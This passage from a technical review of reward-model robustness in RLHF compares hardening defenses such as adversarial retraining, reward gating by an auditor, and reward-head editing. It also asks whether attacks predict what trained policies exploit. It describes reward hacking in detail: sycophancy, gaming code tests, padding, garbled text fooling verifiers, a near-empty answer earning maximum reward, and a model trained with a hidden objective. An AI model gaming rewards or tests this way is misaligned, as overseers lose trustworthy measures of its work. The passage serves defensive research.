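A team could combine Adv-RM with RRM, a method that did well in the same comparison and takes less compute. RRM adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt, so it needs no attacker. Training with Adv-RM was still more stable, which suggests that the reward model learns something from exploits that it doesn't learn from random wrong answers.

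Tamber and colleagues found that policies trained against their hardened reward models stayed closer to the initial model, measured by KL divergence per token. This alone is weak evidence of less exploitation, because a reward model that barely distinguished between answers could also keep a policy close to the initial model. But a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, also preferred the resulting answers more often. On 1,774 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy from the medium-strength hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary one and lost 39.9%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%.

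Stronger hardening gave similar results, even though it made the reward model worse than the ordinary one at predicting held-out preferences. A team choosing between the two by their loss on ordinary pairs would have picked the ordinary model, which led to worse policies.

REFORM had a smaller effect. Its reward models misranked about nine more of 512 ordinary test pairs on the PKU data, and three more on the Anthropic data. Pathmanathan and Huang used the retrained reward model in best-of-16 sampling, PPO and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs, in this case pairs labeled by the reward model. With all three methods, the answers were slightly less harmful and about as readable. But the researchers stopped PPO early, so the experiment doesn't show whether REFORM delays overoptimization.

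### Scaling down suspicious rewards

Instead of retraining the reward model, Beigi and colleagues use $A(x,y)$, the Auditor's probability that a response is genuine, to reduce the reward for likely exploits. During RLHF, the policy receives

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y)\, A(x,y)^\gamma$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is. The researchers used 2 for sycophancy and length bias and 3 for code gaming. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with an Auditor probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, while one with a probability of 0.25 keeps about 6%. If their original rewards were 0.8 and 0.9, the gated rewards would be about 0.65 and 0.06.

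This formula works only if rewards can't be negative. For example, gating would raise the reward of an exploit with a score of −2 and a probability of 0.1 to −0.2. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so anyone who uses gating must first rescale them to be positive.

The researchers compared gating with other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B. One comparison used the Hacker's responses to fine-tune the reward model, then ran ordinary RLHF.

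| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO, no defense | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Gating with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM gets weaker results because its search misses errors that both of its reward models share. They take the better results from retraining on Hacker data as evidence that the Hacker finds more relevant exploits.

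Their explanation of the remaining gap is less convincing. They describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, and the Auditor as continuous protection. But the Auditor's weights are also frozen during RLHF, so the policy could learn to get around it too. The Auditor's advantage may come from repeated training against an adversary's attempts to evade it. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the reward model, as it did in REFORM, which would help explain the lower helpfulness. A fairer comparison would retrain the reward model from scratch for several rounds.

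The Auditor's reported accuracy also depends on the test. In one test on high-scoring sycophancy data, its two error rates were 6.8% and 8.6%. With those rates, it must order at least $0.932 \times 0.914 \approx 85\%$ of genuine–exploit pairs correctly. Elsewhere the paper reports an AUC of 0.82 for sycophancy, which means the Auditor orders 82% of pairs correctly. The two results must therefore come from different sets of responses, with the error rates measured on the easier set.

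A gated reward is still a fixed score that a policy can optimize, so a tester should attack the reward model and the Auditor together.

### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* changes only the last layer of the reward model. This layer, the reward head, is a vector $w_r$ that turns the model's final internal state $h$ into a score, $r = w_r \cdot h$. The method looks at pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a gamed response to a good one. For each category of gaming, it averages the difference in $h$ between the two responses to obtain a direction. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new reward head is

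$$w_r^{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$$

In an invented example, $h$ has two coordinates, one for accuracy and one for confident tone, and $w_r = (1, 0.8)$. A good response at $(2,1)$ scores 2.8, and a gamed one at $(1.5,2)$ scores 3.1. The gamed response differs from the good one by $(-0.5,1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the new head is $(1.12, 0.56)$, and both responses score 2.8. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the new head is $(1.15, 0.5)$, and the gamed response drops to about 2.7 while the good one stays at 2.8.

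The edit multiplies the score change along any of these directions by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the direction's effect on the score, and a higher value makes the reward model penalize what it used to reward. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each of eight reward models, and the values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edits worked best when they reversed the old preference.

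The method needs no training and only about 20 pairs per category, from which it selects the misranked ones. The paper reports that the method raised accuracy in the targeted categories by 21.1 points over the original reward models and 13.7 over the better fine-tuning baseline. The detailed results imply larger gains, of about 24 and 17 points. The paper also claims that accuracy in the other categories improved for all eight models, but the detailed results show that it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

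The researchers didn't use the edited reward models in RLHF, so it is unknown whether the edits improve policies. The edits also cover only kinds of gaming that somebody has already collected. They could serve as a quick repair for a known exploit when there is no time to retrain.

### How retraining goes wrong

Some of the "exploits" may be good answers. When Adv-RM attacked the 340B Nemotron model, people confirmed 79% of the attacks. At that rate, about 210 of 1,000 adversarial pairs would have a rejected response that was no worse than the preferred one. The attacks in the researchers' simulation were more reliable, but a tester can't assume that attacks on a new reward model will be as reliable.

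These errors are hard to notice during training. Every answer from the attacker has the same label, so no contradictory examples raise the loss, and the reward model learns to score the attacker's good answers lower too. Adv-RM selects answers unlike the training data, so the good answers most likely to be wrongly penalized are those in an unfamiliar style. Checking 1,000 pairs by hand is feasible, and testers should drop those that people judge to be ties.

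Adding more pairs can also make the result worse. In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues got the best policies with about 1,000 pairs. They suspect that the exploits are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. For example, if every rejected response lacks punctuation and every preferred one has it, the reward model can fit the new pairs perfectly by rewarding punctuation, without learning to recognize bad content. Adding pairs in which the preferred response also lacks punctuation would remove this shortcut.

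Correcting scores that are too low can create new exploits. Many of the preferred answers that REFORM adds are refusals full of misspellings and stray capitals, so training on them makes the reward model penalize garbled text less. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because they expect the base policy and the KL penalty to keep the policy's own writing clean. That may be reasonable when the policy is optimized only lightly, but the reward model loses one of its defenses against nonsense.

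REFORM's robustness test changed only preferred answers. It made them wordier or more repetitive, or changed the capitalization or spelling of harmful words, and measured how often the reward model stopped preferring them. REFORM made this less common on average, though not for capitalization changes. This shows that the reward model is less likely to underrate good answers, but the test can't show whether it is harder to exploit with bad ones.

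A zero exploit rate after retraining may only mean that the attack used in retraining no longer works. Training a reward model on inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 2.33% to 0.03%, but typos and word edits still succeeded against the same model 85% of the time. Adv-RM's attack failed after two rounds, but the researchers used the same kind of attack for retraining and testing, so other attacks might still work. The failure could also mean that the last attacker did not train properly.

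### Attacks kept out of training

A convincing test of the retrained reward model needs at least one attack that played no part in the retraining. The tester should choose this attack before retraining begins and keep its outputs out of the training pairs and the selection of checkpoints. The attack should also use a different search method from those used in retraining. An Adv-RM attacker with a new random seed still misses errors that both reward models share, whereas masked-language-model swaps or trained preambles could find some of them.

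After retraining, the attack must run against the new weights. Testing the retrained reward model on exploits saved from the old one shows only whether it has learned those examples. The saved exploits are useful for checking that later versions still resist them, but they can't reveal new exploits.

How well protection transfers depends on how similar the exploits are. Beigi and colleagues trained Auditors on one kind of exploit and used them in RLHF runs on all three kinds.

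| Auditor trained on | Code gaming | Summary length (tokens) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 61.3% | 347 | 72.4% |
| Sycophancy | 48.2% | 178 | 38.4% |
| Length bias | 51.6% | 162 | 42.1% |
| Code gaming | 19.6% | 246 | 54.8% |
| All three | 21.4% | 165 | 39.2% |

Protection transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, but much less between either of these and code gaming. A team that trained an Auditor on sycophancy and held out only length bias would overestimate its protection against other exploits. At least one held-out attack should target a very different kind of failure.

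### Whether fresh human feedback is enough

Some alignment researchers doubt that reward models need to be robust, because RLHF uses them only to train a policy. If people keep labeling the policy's latest answers, each update to the reward model can correct the errors that the policy has begun to exploit. The reward model then has to be accurate only for answers similar to those the policy currently writes, and only until the next update. On this view, an exploitable reward model wastes some labels and training time but does little lasting harm, and developers have a commercial reason to fix visible failures.

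In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, new labels reduced overoptimization, which partly supports this. The argument also explains why a reward model that fails on every string of gibberish may still be good enough to train a chat assistant.

The main reply is that labels may arrive too late. A policy run in the Adv-RM experiments took about 12 hours, so if the reward model were updated weekly, as in Bai and colleagues' work, the run would finish long before the next update. The team could pause training to wait for labels, but frequent pauses make training slow and expensive. The problem may grow if future policies have to learn skills that their base models lack, because this would take many more training steps, and more labels to keep the reward model accurate throughout.

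Feedback also covers only the answers that people see. If a policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 5,000 labeled answers has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. A training run that samples a million answers would produce the exploit about 100 times and could reinforce it each time. An attack can find such an exploit before it becomes common and supply hundreds of examples of it.

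Proponents of robustness also worry that a policy might learn to exploit the reward model between updates, and that later feedback might only teach it to hide the habit from labelers instead of removing it. One proposed safeguard is to train a policy against the current reward model, have people label its answers, and retrain the reward model on those labels. The team then returns the policy to its earlier checkpoint before training it again, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the faulty rewards. This method uses ordinary training as the attack, but the team has to repeat part of every run.

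The case for hardening is therefore weakest when labels are frequent, runs are short and people can easily recognize bad answers. It is stronger for long runs between updates, and for reward models that other teams use to rank or filter text, which may never be retrained on new labels.

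## Whether attack results predict what ordinary RLHF policies exploit

A team that has attacked its reward model wants to know what will happen when it trains a policy with ordinary RLHF. The attack's exploit rate might match how often the trained policy produces exploits. Even if the two rates differ, exploit rates might still rank several reward models correctly, so that the team can choose the safest. The attack might also reveal which flaws the policy will exploit.

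An attack can correctly rank reward models by how exploitable they are without predicting how often ordinary policies exploit them or which flaws those policies use. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against one reward model and 60% against another, while ordinary policies exploit them in 20% and 5% of answers. The attack ranks the two models correctly, but its success rates are much higher than the policies' exploitation rates, and the policies may use flaws that the attack never found.

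### The size of the rate

Bukharin and colleagues measured how often an attacker and an ordinary RLHF policy exploited the same reward models. They trained the ordinary policy for three times the best number of steps (240 steps with real data) and used the same tests to count exploits for both. The simulation figures below are for training prompts. People judged the answers for the three public reward models.

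| Reward model and test | Ordinary policy, overtrained | Adv-RM attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard test | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Simulation, strict test | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Skywork 27B, standard test | 20.0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 70B, standard test | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron 340B, standard test | 17.7% | 78.9% |

The attacker's rate was 3.5 to 5 times the policy's on the public reward models, 12 times on the simulation's standard test and 33 times on its strict test. Because the ratio varies this much, a tester can't estimate the rate for ordinary training by dividing the attack rate by a fixed number.

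Even the policy's rates probably overstate the harm. Training raises the policy's scores, so its answer will usually outscore the comparison answer. The standard test then depends mostly on whether people think the policy's answer is worse, and it doesn't count prompts where the policy improved. A policy whose answers are better on 60% of prompts, equal on 20% and worse on 20% would have an exploit rate of up to 20%, although training had helped overall. Even TextFooler, a weak attack, had rates similar to the policy's.

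The gap was much smaller in ARA, whose Hacker starts from the same model as the ordinary policy and has a KL penalty. In their transfer experiment, Beigi and colleagues give rates of 68.9% for sycophancy and 59.7% for code gaming for the Hacker trained on all three domains, compared with 72.4% and 61.3% for ordinary PPO. But the PPO figures are identical to those of the Hackers trained on sycophancy alone and code gaming alone. Separate training runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point in both domains, so the paper may have used the same numbers twice. Its main results give slightly different figures for PPO on the same base model:

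| Behavior | SFT model | Standard PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Hacker trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 71.8% | 57.6% | 68.9% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 60.8% | 47.9% | 59.7% |

The Hacker's rates are within 3 points of standard PPO's but 11 to 12 points above those of PPO with a KL penalty. The latter is arguably the fairer comparison, because most RLHF runs use a KL penalty. Either way, the Hacker's rates are much closer than Adv-RM's to those of ordinary training.

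The Hacker is nearly an ordinary RLHF policy. Its main addition is a reward for avoiding detection, whereas Adv-RM's objective encourages its attacker to write badly. But an attacker that closely imitates RLHF needs about as much compute as RLHF. It saves compute only if it is smaller than the planned policy or trains for less time, and either difference could make its results less predictive of what that policy exploits.

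The policy's own exploitation rate also depends on how researchers measure it. When Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with standard PPO, it gave up correct answers in 67.6% of tests where a user disagreed. When they analyzed the reward model's internal activations, they placed at most 26% of the policy's outputs for sycophancy in the region of high reward and poor alignment. A test designed to provoke sycophancy will find more of it than a sample of ordinary outputs, so an attack rate can match at most one of these figures.

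### Ranking reward models

A team choosing between reward models only needs to know how they rank by exploitability. When people judged the results, Bukharin and colleagues' attacker did best against Skywork 27B, followed by Nemotron 70B and then Nemotron 340B. The ordinary RLHF policy produced the most exploits against Nemotron 70B, followed by Skywork 27B and then Nemotron 340B, so the two rankings agreed only on the least exploited model.

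These data can't show whether the true rankings differ. The policy's rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, and the largest difference between them is 6 points, with a standard error of about 8, so any order is plausible. Three models are also too few, because two random rankings of three models agree completely one time in six.

The picture changes when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge:

| Method | Skywork 27B | Nemotron 340B | Nemotron 70B |
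|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM attacker | 99% | 76% | 71% |
| Ordinary policy, overtrained | 32% | 23% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 56% | 38% | 27% |

All three methods now rank the reward models in the same order. But people judged that the policy trained against the 70B model succeeded in 23.6% of cases, more than three times the rate DeepSeek found. If DeepSeek tends to miss the flaws that the 70B model rewards, it will lower every rate for that model, and the rankings will agree even if the attack predicts nothing. A study of prediction should have people judge at least a large sample of both the attacks and the policies' answers.

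*Reward Under Attack* gives an example in which the ranking reversed. After the static changes and the search for adversarial tokens, it used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, and the paper tested two of its three reward models this way.

| Measurement | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
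|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score from 100 adversarial tokens, 2025 problems | +0.62 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Reward reached in ordinary training | Above 0.8 | Not tested | 1.0 |
| Accuracy in ordinary training | 3–4% at its peak | Not tested | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen reward model looked safest under the token attack, but the policy trained against it reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps. The attack could only add text to a flawed solution, so the wrong steps kept the lowest step score low. A policy can leave those steps out, and this one learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. A tester could have found this exploit in minutes by scoring a few empty or one-line answers.

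The paper's summary reports that the trained policies had rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but in the detailed results only the Qwen run clearly passed 0.9. The low accuracy is also hard to interpret. The 2024 examination has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The policy may have been too small to solve more of them under any reward, which would have left exploits as the easiest way to score well. A more capable policy might have earned some of the reward by solving problems correctly.

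The static changes don't give a clear ranking either. When solutions are paired with unrelated questions, the paper's plots show a much larger penalty from the Skywork 7B model, but the appendix reports a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Inserting false assumptions lowered Qwen's scores by an average of 0.78 and Skywork's by only 0.15. By most of these averages, the Qwen model appears better at detecting the changes, yet it failed completely in training.

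### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts as well

An attack is worth running only if it predicts what policies will exploit better than a simple accuracy test does. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers for mathematics, which decide whether a model's answer matches the known solution. They fine-tuned a small verifier and tested it on answers that a rule-based program had not marked as correct. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6 on math benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the original. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned verifiers were more vulnerable to reward hacking, despite their accuracy.

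Simple attack patterns, such as empty characters and garbled text, easily fooled the generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, were much more robust. A policy trained with one of them showed no reward hacking, so in this case the attack's failure correctly predicted the training result.

Successful attacks were less informative. The original verifier is also generative, and the patterns fooled it too, but training with it still produced a better policy than training with rules alone. This may be partly because training used the verifier only for answers that the rules had rejected, although a policy could still have exploited it there. Attacks of this kind may be more reliable for showing that a verifier is safe to train with than for showing that it is unsafe, but a single run without exploitation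 is weak evidence for that.

Judge accuracy predicted which judge was exploited less in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where judge models scored medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. Training against GPT-OSS-120B led to less exploitation, though the policy still got credit that the panel rejected. With only two judges, even a random measure would rank them correctly half the time.

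### Predicting the kind of failure

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) made predictions before training and then checked them. They used a fixed set of test answers instead of an attack, and their reward came from programs instead of a learned reward model. Their policy had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request, such as the user's role. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features determined each decision and how good each explanation was.

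They then damaged the scoring in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each scorer's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two prepared explanations, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether each scorer rated explanations too high or too low on average.

| What the scorer checks | Selection error | True quality after training |
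|---|---|---|
| Everything (exact scorer) | 0 | 0.871 |
| Everything, but it confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The policy started at 0.731. Selection error ranks the scorers correctly by the damage they did, except for the one that checks only the decision, which had by far the highest error but did less damage than two others. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and got full marks from it, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. A high error rate alone doesn't show whether a scorer rewards something bad or is too uninformative to exploit.

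The two most damaging scorers both ignored irrelevant citations, and the policies learned to pad their explanations. In one example, the policy cited eight features although only three determined the decision. The researchers could predict the kind of failure from the selection error, the direction of the scoring errors, and how often the reward reached its maximum in a short pilot run.

The attack results could not predict how severe the damage would be. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, the scorer that checked whether the citations were sufficient always did some damage, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors, but its size varied between settings. Some of the prepared explanations were padded, so the researchers had already anticipated the exploit the policies later found. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an earlier arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues,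 in which systematic verifier errors led to anything from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which.

### Whether policies use the same flaws

Adv-RM's exploits, such as nonsense in the middle of an answer, look quite different from the overtrained policy's excessive formatting. But Bukharin and colleagues don't count how often each flaw occurred, so some overlap is possible.

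*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews earlier cases and concludes that reward hacking mostly exploits surface features of meaningful text. A perfect success rate with TOMPA's gibberish therefore does little to predict which readable flaws a policy will learn.

In ARA, the Hacker and the ordinary PPO policy both became sycophantic and gamed code tests. But the researchers chose those behaviors in advance and measured no others. If the PPO policy had also learned to invent citations, the comparison wouldn't have shown whether the Hacker had found that flaw in the reward model.

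*Reward Under Attack* used a simple experiment to find out what one policy had learned. The researchers rephrased the solutions of the policy trained against Skywork 1.5B without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. On the 2025 problems, the untrained policy's average reward was 0.246. Training raised it to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was

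$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rephrasing. It could come from better mathematics, but the reward model could also have overrated the solutions' structure or claims, which rephrasing would not change.

The static test would not have predicted this dependence on wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the Skywork 7B model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Ordinary solutions seldom contain the wording that a reward model overrates, so rephrasing them barely lowers their scores. Training makes that wording common because the policy is rewarded for using it. However, the two results come from reward models of different sizes, and the 1.5B model may have been more sensitive to wording from the start.

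### Measuring the uptake of known flaws

To learn whether a policy uses the flaws that an attack found, a tester has to check for each flaw specifically. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. It reproduces an earlier Anthropic experiment in which teams of auditors investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit a list of biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that end with a film recommendation.

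They first trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases. They then trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the ones that showed more of the biases, leaving five biases out of this second stage. For each of the five held-out biases and five of the trained ones, they wrote 100 prompts on which the bias could clearly apply. For example, a request for a recipe gives the model an opportunity to add chocolate. A judge model decided whether each answer showed the bias. After training on the pairs, the model showed both the trained and the held-out biases more often.

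The experiment doesn't show that ordinary policies discover flaws in reward models, because the model had already read about the biases in the documents. A classifier that counted the listed biases also took the place of a learned reward model, and training used direct preference optimization, so the model didn't have to find rewarding behavior by trial and error. The result for held-out biases does suggest that a model that has read about a flaw may exploit it without ever being rewarded for it. A forecast based only on how often the SFT model produces an exploit by chance would miss this possibility.

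The same measurement can be used with real reward models. For each flaw the attack finds, the tester writes prompts on which it could appear and compares how often the SFT model and the RLHF policy show it. The SFT model's rate matters because some flaws, such as long answers, are common before RLHF. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 7 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% could easily be chance, while a rise from 0% to 10% almost certainly isn't.

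### Indirect evidence from hardened reward models

If retraining a reward model on an attack's exploits delays overoptimization, ordinary policies may have been using some of the same flaws. Adv-RM's retraining let policies improve for two to three times as many steps, and Tamber and colleagues' policies also did better when trained against hardened reward models.

But the extra data could help without fixing any flaw that the policy would have exploited. RRM was also a strong defense, although it involves no search for exploits. Hardening may make a reward model less likely to give high scores to unusual text in general, which would slow many kinds of exploitation. The lower KL divergence that Tamber and colleagues observed fits both explanations.

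Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. In the first, researchers would retrain the target reward model on exploits found by attacking a different one. Adv-RM's exploits seldom transfer, so the new training pairs would resemble the originals but fix few of the target's own vulnerabilities. If RLHF training still stayed stable for just as long, fixing those specific vulnerabilities would not explain the benefit.

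The other experiment would randomly split the known flaws into two halves, retrain the reward model on only one half, run ordinary RLHF, and measure how often the policy exploits each flaw. If hardening fixes only the specific flaws used in retraining, the policy should exploit those less and the others about as much as before. If exploitation of both halves becomes equally rare, the effect is general.

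### Attackers that are weaker than the policy

The attackers in these experiments were small. Adv-RM's attacker started from a model with 8 billion parameters and ARA's Hacker from one with 7 billion. A developer may use the same reward model to train a far larger policy, which could still find exploits when a small attacker finds none.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* proves that an attacker's worst case is at least as bad as training's, but it assumes that the attacker can reach every policy that training could reach. A small model often can't. For example, to exploit a reward model with a long proof that contains one subtle error, a model has to get the rest of the proof right. A weaker attacker makes clumsier errors, which the reward model may catch, and the tester would then see a low exploit rate.

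Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers rejected more correct answers as the models producing the answers became stronger, because the stronger models solved problems whose answers the rules handled badly. These errors were false rejections, not exploits, but they show that a verifier's error rate on a weak model's answers may not hold for a stronger model's.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized no more than a smaller one. This is some evidence that larger policies don't exploit reward models more, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

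An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker can write. A small policy that could write whole answers succeeded against the Qwen process reward model after a token search with access to the gradients had failed.

A tester can reduce uncertainty about what the planned policy will exploit by starting the attacker from that policy's SFT model, letting it write complete answers, and allowing it at least as many scored responses as the real run will use. If that takes too much compute, the tester can get some guidance by running attackers of several smaller sizes. If the exploit rate rises from 10% to 20% to 35% as the attacker grows, a larger policy could exceed 35%. A flat rate is more reassuring, although a new kind of exploit could still appear at an untested size.

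### A study that could settle the question

To test this directly, researchers would have to run one attack on many reward models, then train a policy against each with ordinary RLHF. They would publish the attack, its budget, the success criterion and the predictions before training any policy. Otherwise they could try several attacks and report the one that happened to match the results.

The reward models should differ in their base models, preference data and size. Twenty copies that differ only in random seed would probably have similar exploit rates, leaving little variation to predict. Models from the same family also tend to share faults, so twenty reward models built on five base models provide less independent evidence than twenty built on different base models.

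For the RLHF runs to be comparable, each should start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts. The researchers should also rescale every reward model's scores to have the same spread on SFT answers, because otherwise the same KL coefficient would be a weak penalty for one reward model and a strong one for another. They should compare the policies at several fixed KL distances as well as at the end of training, because a reward model that fails late might look safe at one checkpoint and dangerous at the next.

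Even twenty reward models would give a rough answer. Suppose the correlation between attack rates and policy rates turns out to be 0.5. The usual method for a confidence interval transforms the correlation $r$ so that its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ across $n = 20$ reward models, Fisher's $z$ is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.24. Transforming the limits back gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.07 to 0.77, so attack results could be anywhere from nearly useless to very useful as a predictor. With fifty reward models and the same $r$, the interval would narrow to about 0.26 to 0.68.

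Measurement error in the individual rates makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation of the rates across reward models and $s$ is the standard error of each measured rate, the reliability of the measurement is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$. On average, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 and the true standard deviation is 20 percentage points for attack rates and 5 for policy rates, the observed correlation would average only 0.49 when each rate has a standard error of 6 points, which is about what 50 human judgments give. Using roughly 200 judgments per rate would halve the standard errors and raise the average observed correlation to 0.68.

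The analysis should also include each reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. If accuracy predicts the policies' exploit rates as well as the attack results do, a team has no reason to run the attack as a forecast, though it may still want the exploits for retraining.

To compare flaws, annotators would read a mixture of answers from the attacks, the RLHF policies and the SFT model without knowing the source of each. They would describe what is wrong in each bad answer, and a second group would sort the descriptions into categories. Suppose an attack found ten categories of flaw and the policy trained against the same reward model showed five, three of which the attack had also found. The attack would have predicted 60% of the policy's categories, and 30% of its predictions would have been correct.

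Those figures need a baseline, because some flaws, such as padding, are likely to turn up in any attack. The researchers could compare the flaws each policy exploits with those found by attacking a different reward model. If that second attack also found three of the policy's five flaws, the original attack would have revealed nothing specific to its target.

Training and attacking twenty reward models, with three RLHF runs for each, would take about 16,000 A100 GPU hours based on the GPU time reported for Adv-RM, or roughly 12 weeks on a machine with eight GPUs. The study would also need 16,000 human judgments if it used 200 for each attack and 200 for each RLHF run.
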